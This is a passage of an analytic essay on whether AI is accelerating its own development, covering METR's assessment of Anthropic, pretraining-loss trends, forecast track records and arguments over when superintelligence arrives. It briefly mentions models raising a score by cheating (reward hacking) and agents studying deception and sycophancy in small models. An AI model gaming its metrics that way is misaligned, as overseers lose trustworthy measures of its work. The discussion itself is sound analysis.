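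Limited computing power could also hold back the loop at the training stage. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose study both Tadepalli and Cunningham's team use, could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run contributed 2,700-fold of this. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find excellent algorithms they could not take advantage of. One reply is that researchers concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

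However, the supply of computing power will probably keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Owners of more capable AI also earn more money to spend on chips, so this second, slower feedback loop could ease the shortage that limits the first.

AI may improve some parts of AI development much more than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Progress would look explosive while AI was improving the easy parts and then stall, as in Thorstad's bottleneck objection, unless AI learned to improve the other parts too.

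Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to judge the loop that does not require first settling the value of σ. They would measure how much each improvement in AI raises overall research output. To track AI improvement, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They assume that *r* is 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop can then sustain itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

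The actual gain per point has been lower so far. The index rose 16 points between a Claude model of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold increase would average only about 9 per cent a point. But they think the effect of each point is growing. If the first eight points had raised productivity by a third and the next eight had tripled it, the average would be the same, but each of the last eight points would have added nearly 15 per cent, about what the loop needs to sustain itself.

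## What measurements show of the loop so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look an outsider has taken at the loop inside a company. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates but does accept free use of their models, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

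METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on *well-specified tasks*, those with a clear test of success.

### How firm the doubling is

METR tracked progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

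The interval accounts only for noise within one analysis of the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

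*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times that earlier pace, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

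Readers have to take some of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

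METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also complained that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

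By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

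The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

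Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
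2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Cotra guesses that AI must be multiplying research labour by about ten.

She stresses that this is more like letting each researcher live through ten working days in one calendar day than giving each a team of ten.

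The second step is the most doubtful, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. If labour is a poorer substitute, the necessary multiple is larger and may be impossible to reach. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. So if AI labour has made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the elasticity must be above 0.5. This is some evidence against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck, though AI may also have helped by picking better experiments, which would raise the value of the same chips.

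Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people judge such speed-ups poorly. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to doubt even those answers. Anthropic also reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first used internally. In response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

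Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the increase implies researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. As a simplified illustration, if research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else held fixed, eight times as much code doubles the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

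Anthropic has also published figures on how much of the work its AI does. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic gives each new model a standard test of speeding up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

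Writing most of the code is different from deciding what to investigate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. His projection implies that people still led most of it in late 2026.

### What pretraining loss adds

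*Pretraining loss* depends much less than benchmark scores do on which tasks people choose to test. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage.

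In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a language model's loss is calculated. The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities over every token in a text. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

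On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most other techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He wanted developers to compare their figures and perhaps base shared limits on them, and he thought this justified showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

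The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of their training. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

These numbers look tiny because they are averages per token, and the effect multiplies over a longer text. A year of progress at the old rate would make a model assign about nine times as much probability to a typical 100-token passage of the code, while a year at the new rate would make it assign about six million times as much. The acceleration is also surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each doubling of computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in computing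 power should make the curve flatten.

Some of the sevenfold change may come from how OpenAI measured it. The company says it had little held-out text to test on, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely but mentions another possible problem. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the progress between those two models and made the earlier slope look too shallow.

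The old slope was also a poor guide to how fast AI was improving. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet its products became far more capable, mostly through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Loss falling seven times as fast therefore does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

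The broader indices do not show a matching break for OpenAI's models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use more output tokens. If so, better use of long chains of reasoning could have kept capability scores rising while loss was flat. Slower gains from such reasoning in 2026 could then have offset the benefit of better pretraining.

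Loss can fall because a company trains with more computing power or because it has better algorithms, and only better algorithms would be evidence of a software loop. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation for the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. On METR's two lines, loss fell by about 0.16 between early 2024 and November 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. Averaged over that period, progress is still faster than 0.022 a year, but less than three times as fast.

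We have better information about the balance between algorithms and compute at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capability in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

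This makes a software loop more plausible and slightly lowers Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to double the pace of progress. If algorithms had contributed four-fifths of past progress, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast, which would take about five times the labour rather than six to nine times. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A final training run can be fairly cheap and still depend on a huge number of experiments.

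### Research without an answer key

Almost all of these measurements cover work that a computer can check. The loop also requires choosing good questions and recognising promising ideas, and the evidence on that is much less impressive.

AI does very well when the goal is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is real research, and it covers most of the loop, from having an idea to testing it. But people had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them, so an agent could try many ideas and keep whichever scored best.

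Judging an idea before anyone has tested it seems harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The below-chance score could easily be bad luck, but there is no sign of the rapid improvement models have shown on coding tests.

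This weakens the argument that AI could get around the compute bottleneck by choosing better ideas and running fewer experiments. An AI with poor judgement can still make progress by testing more ideas, but that uses more computing power. However, *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who can also be wrong about which proposals are promising, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

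The "shadow evaluations" of 2026 tested whole research projects. An AI attempted the questions behind papers that had not yet been published, so it could not have copied the answers. The papers' authors judged its attempts and rejected them. These judges knew the questions as well as anyone, but they may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own.

Even in programming, passing automated tests is not always enough. METR's *Notes* describe a study of changes that AI agents had proposed to real software projects. All the changes passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The agents dated from before March 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Still, a company that measures its progress mostly with automated tests is likely to overestimate how much its AI contributes to research.

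Tests can also understate progress if they become too easy for the models being tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### A one-off speed-up or a loop

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam published the essay *Where's the intelligence explosion?* Sceptics could find much support in the public record at the time. Mowshowitz, who expects an explosion fairly soon, grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, when Mythos Preview appeared, and no other change in the rate of progress.

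Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, while Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher cited by Mowshowitz, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But the data are still consistent with a large jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line. The result fitted quite well, with progress 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before.

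A different objection accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread of short posts, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, in the second half of 2024. Nobody credited AI agents for that, since they were not yet good enough. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024, so their doubling in late 2025 might be the same improvement arriving a year later. The best models overall are also not improving four times as fast as they did originally, as they should be if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first.

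Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration on three of the four measures it checked. The exception was a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This pattern supports nostalgebraist's view that a new training method can produce a large speed-up by itself. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025. METR disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

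But reasoning training cannot explain OpenAI's pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss before reasoning training begins. Sceptics therefore need a second explanation for OpenAI, such as gw's backlog of research. Both explanations fit what is publicly known about the companies, but it would be something of a coincidence if two unrelated catch-ups happened just as AI took over most of the programming.

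Measurements over a longer period would help. dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the break. The table shows three simple ways the index could continue. In the last row, the pace grows by a factor of 1.9 every year.

| Points gained | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 29 | 15 | 15 |
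| Lasting speed-up | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Continuing acceleration | 29 | 55 | 105 |

The three are identical in the first year, and METR had only about a year of data after the break. Individual models within that year give some clues, but there are too few to distinguish a jump from a change of slope with much confidence.

Cotra argues that the middle row would require a growing contribution from AI, not a one-off improvement. Suppose AI multiplied research labour by ten and then stopped improving at research. Progress would be fast at first, but the easy ideas would run out sooner and the pace would gradually fall back towards its old level. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so if progress stays twice as fast for several years without faster growth in computing power, AI must be adding more labour each year.

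Even that would not prove that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic buys more chips and hires more people every year, and without them AI's growing contribution might not make up for new ideas getting harder to find. A software intelligence explosion would require the returns to research to stay above 1 with a fixed supply of chips. To estimate those returns, outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments and what happens to progress when computing power runs short. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the parts Anthropic redacted include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

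## Whether it is near

METR's data cover about a year since Anthropic's progress sped up, so anyone who wants a date for superintelligence has to extrapolate. People have been doing that for sixty years. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2005 Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He set the singularity at 2045, when he thought the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

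Only Good's date has passed, and a forecast of "more likely than not" can easily be wrong and still have been reasonable. Vinge's window has four years left. His dates and Kurzweil's look better now than they did in 2010, but people still quote them partly because they look better. The two forecasts also aren't independent, since both men relied on the falling price of computing.

### How recent forecasts have done

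Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

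| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

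The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

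These misses probably share a cause. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Some forecasters did much better than the ones Todd scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

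Company leaders' boldest forecasts have a worse record than their six-month ones. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* mentions Elon Musk's incorrect prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast still has a year left.

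Todd's results are a good reason to expect AI to pass particular tests sooner than most panels predict. They are weaker evidence that superintelligence is near, because most of the tests have answers a computer can check, and AI is best at that kind of work.

### What the current forecasts are forecasts of

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the next century, but they refer to different events. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) asked about a Nobel-level discovery. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do this on at least nine-tenths of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

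The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a well-known scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts two events. The first is a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if those humans were the best in the world. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually everything. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give dates for both, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

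The last large survey of AI researchers before December 2024 took place in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews its results, which depended heavily on the wording of the questions.

| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
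| Anthropic staff | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
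| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |

The dates in the last two rows should be much closer together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could do every job. The 69-year difference suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view. Their answers had also changed quickly, with the 2047 date 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2022.

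The institute's date of 2050 assumes that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. On that assumption the chance of such AI by 2050 is 50 per cent, so the overall chance is only about 40 per cent. The experts' median on the same assumption was a 75 per cent chance by 2065, which suggests that the overall chance would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

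But the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. In April and May 2026, the experts gave a median date of 2030 for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. By the time the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had reached three hours and six minutes. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track.

None of these events amounts to superintelligence as Chalmers defined it. The institute's closest question was about AI's impact, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent.

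Lifland and colleagues abruptly moved their forecasts earlier. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 was likely, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance.

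They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Most of these methods start from data about Anthropic, so an error in those data would affect them together, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. But they don't know why the model had failed to predict that speed-up, and whatever was wrong with it could also affect the new date.

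Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in the technology they are building.

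The two groups can agree on a narrower forecast. Twenty-two researchers, including the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, wrote a paper together. They think AI could take over most complex, months-long AI research projects within two years, according to 정 (2026) in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

### The case for soon

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He uses the word for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to his superintelligence.

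Patel's argument starts from how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks progress was this fast because a computer can check the answers, so a model can keep trying combinations of ideas from different fields until one works.

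Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of proofs is worth less to them than a good new concept. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can test that.

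His best example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew about its main ingredient, a technique called attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless AI that knew the whole literature might have done so. But the right combination is easier to see in hindsight, and researchers in 2015 would have had many others to test.

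AI research differs most from mathematics in how ideas are tested. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing an idea for training a model requires scarce chips and gives a noisy result. So AI research could be as checkable as mathematics in principle and still move much more slowly.

Patel thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Once AI can do all of this work, Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

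*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published later that month, answers several objections from readers. One reader who uses AI at work every day saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed. He thinks that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, partly because it can't learn on the job as they do, and that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't be his video editor. But he argues that better research produces better learning methods, which make AI better at everything. GPT-6 is narrow by human standards, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did.

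Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, and that people have to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel answered that pretraining loss is already such a score and suggested others, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

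Pretraining loss is hard to fake if the company keeps the test text secret, but OpenAI's record shows that it can miss much of the improvement in a company's products. The general relativity test would be a very good measure of originality, but a company would have to train a separate model for each attempt, and nearly all the attempts would presumably fail. Patel's better reply is that a real advance in learning shows up on many measures at once. If that is true, no single measure has to be perfect. The inventors of the transformer, for example, were trying to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too.

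Wu also argued that progress depends on data, which somebody has to create. Patel had studied this with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, by comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. But most of the gains in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. An automated researcher could presumably do the same. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether AI could create good practice tasks for law or medicine without help from lawyers and doctors.

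### The case for later

Few serious critics still expect AI to stop improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect its capabilities to keep rising quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They disagree with Patel about how much we can infer from AI's success on checkable tasks. They see a large and growing gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks, based partly on the research projects whose results expert reviewers rejected in 2026. If open-ended work needs a different kind of ability, AI could go on proving theorems for years without being able to run a research programme.

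This is a good objection to simple extrapolation from benchmarks. It is less effective against Patel's argument, because he claims that AI companies can make progress without much open-ended work, not that AI is good at it. The two sides therefore disagree most about how much of AI research is open-ended, and there is little public evidence on that.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, developed this idea earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but were tools that people adopted over time, rather than something like a separate species. In medicine, for example, AI might find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and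 colleagues want to study how to make trials faster, so they don't treat the delay as fixed.

The forecasts Todd scored support them on this point, since AI passed tests earlier than forecast while GDP and employment hardly moved. But slow institutions are a much better reason to expect a delay in AI's effects than in superintelligence itself. An AI company can use its models for its own research before hospitals or courts adopt them. It could build a superintelligence while most workplaces were still learning to use the previous generation of AI. People would then share the world with such a mind for some time before it changed much in their daily lives.

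Some people expect the AI itself to take decades. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, said on Patel's podcast in April 2025 that he expected AI able to replace any remote worker in about 2045. He pointed out that new general abilities had each needed a huge increase in computing power, and that spending on chips could grow only so much further before it took up an implausible share of the economy. He also doubted that reasoning alone drives technology forward, because people learn much by building and using things.

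The argument from computing power looks weaker than it did then. In his account of Anthropic, Kaplan credits better algorithms, not chips, with most of the recent growth in capability. Erdil's point about learning from the world has held up better. AI has made its most impressive advances in mathematics and programming, where it can practise without physical experiments. A company can't generate a million years of laboratory experience in the same way, because cells take time to grow and machines to break.

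A superintelligence would have to be good at experimental science, which is an intellectual activity, though it would not have to be good at plumbing. Patel can reply that a much better learner would need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for their results. That wait would probably delay machines that far exceed us at everything more than it would delay machines that far exceed us at mathematics.

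### What to watch before the end of 2028

Open-ended research would do more to settle the disagreement than further proofs of famous theorems, which both sides expect. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models. If Patel and Lifland's group are right, expert reviewers should start accepting papers that AI has produced by itself, probably in 2027. If the gap between checkable and open-ended work is as deep as Kapoor and colleagues suspect, reviewers should still be rejecting most such papers after benchmark scores have improved much further.

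Hiring at AI companies would also be evidence of whether the singularity is near. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would have little need for human ones, so if the top companies are still competing for senior researchers at the end of 2028, the 2027 forecasts were almost certainly wrong. The share of research that AI leads is a less reliable sign, because the companies decide what counts as leading.

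Patel also predicts that progress in AI research will spread to everything else within about a year. If AI does nearly all the research at Anthropic by the end of 2027, then on his view the models of late 2028 should be able to learn an ordinary office job by doing it, as a new employee does. If those models excelled at AI research but still couldn't edit a video without constant help, the sceptics would be right that the ability is narrow, even though Patel had been right that AI research would be automated.

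The price of renting computing power is another clue. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this price had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year but had just risen by 30 per cent in four months. An hour on one widely used chip cost about $2. If the chip could do the work of a skilled office worker, companies should be willing to pay much more, perhaps up to the worker's wage of around $50 an hour. A lasting rise towards that level would suggest that AI was replacing skilled labour and that chips were scarce, though a shortage of chips could also raise the price without any change in what AI can do.

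Relying on any one of these signs would be a mistake. Todd also wanted to see whether Mythos Preview could complete six-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, which would have suggested that progress was accelerating. METR measured just over three hours, but by November METR had concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed.

New evidence will also affect some forecasts more than others. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would quickly refute Erdil's date, or at least make it very hard to defend. If 2028 ends without one, Lifland and colleagues' date will have been too early, but Patel's will still be two years away.

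## Whether people can choose how large the gap becomes

Lifland's group assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Vinge thought nobody could slow it for long, and wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will. He expected the work to continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He thought a country that outlawed such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

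### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each pair gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

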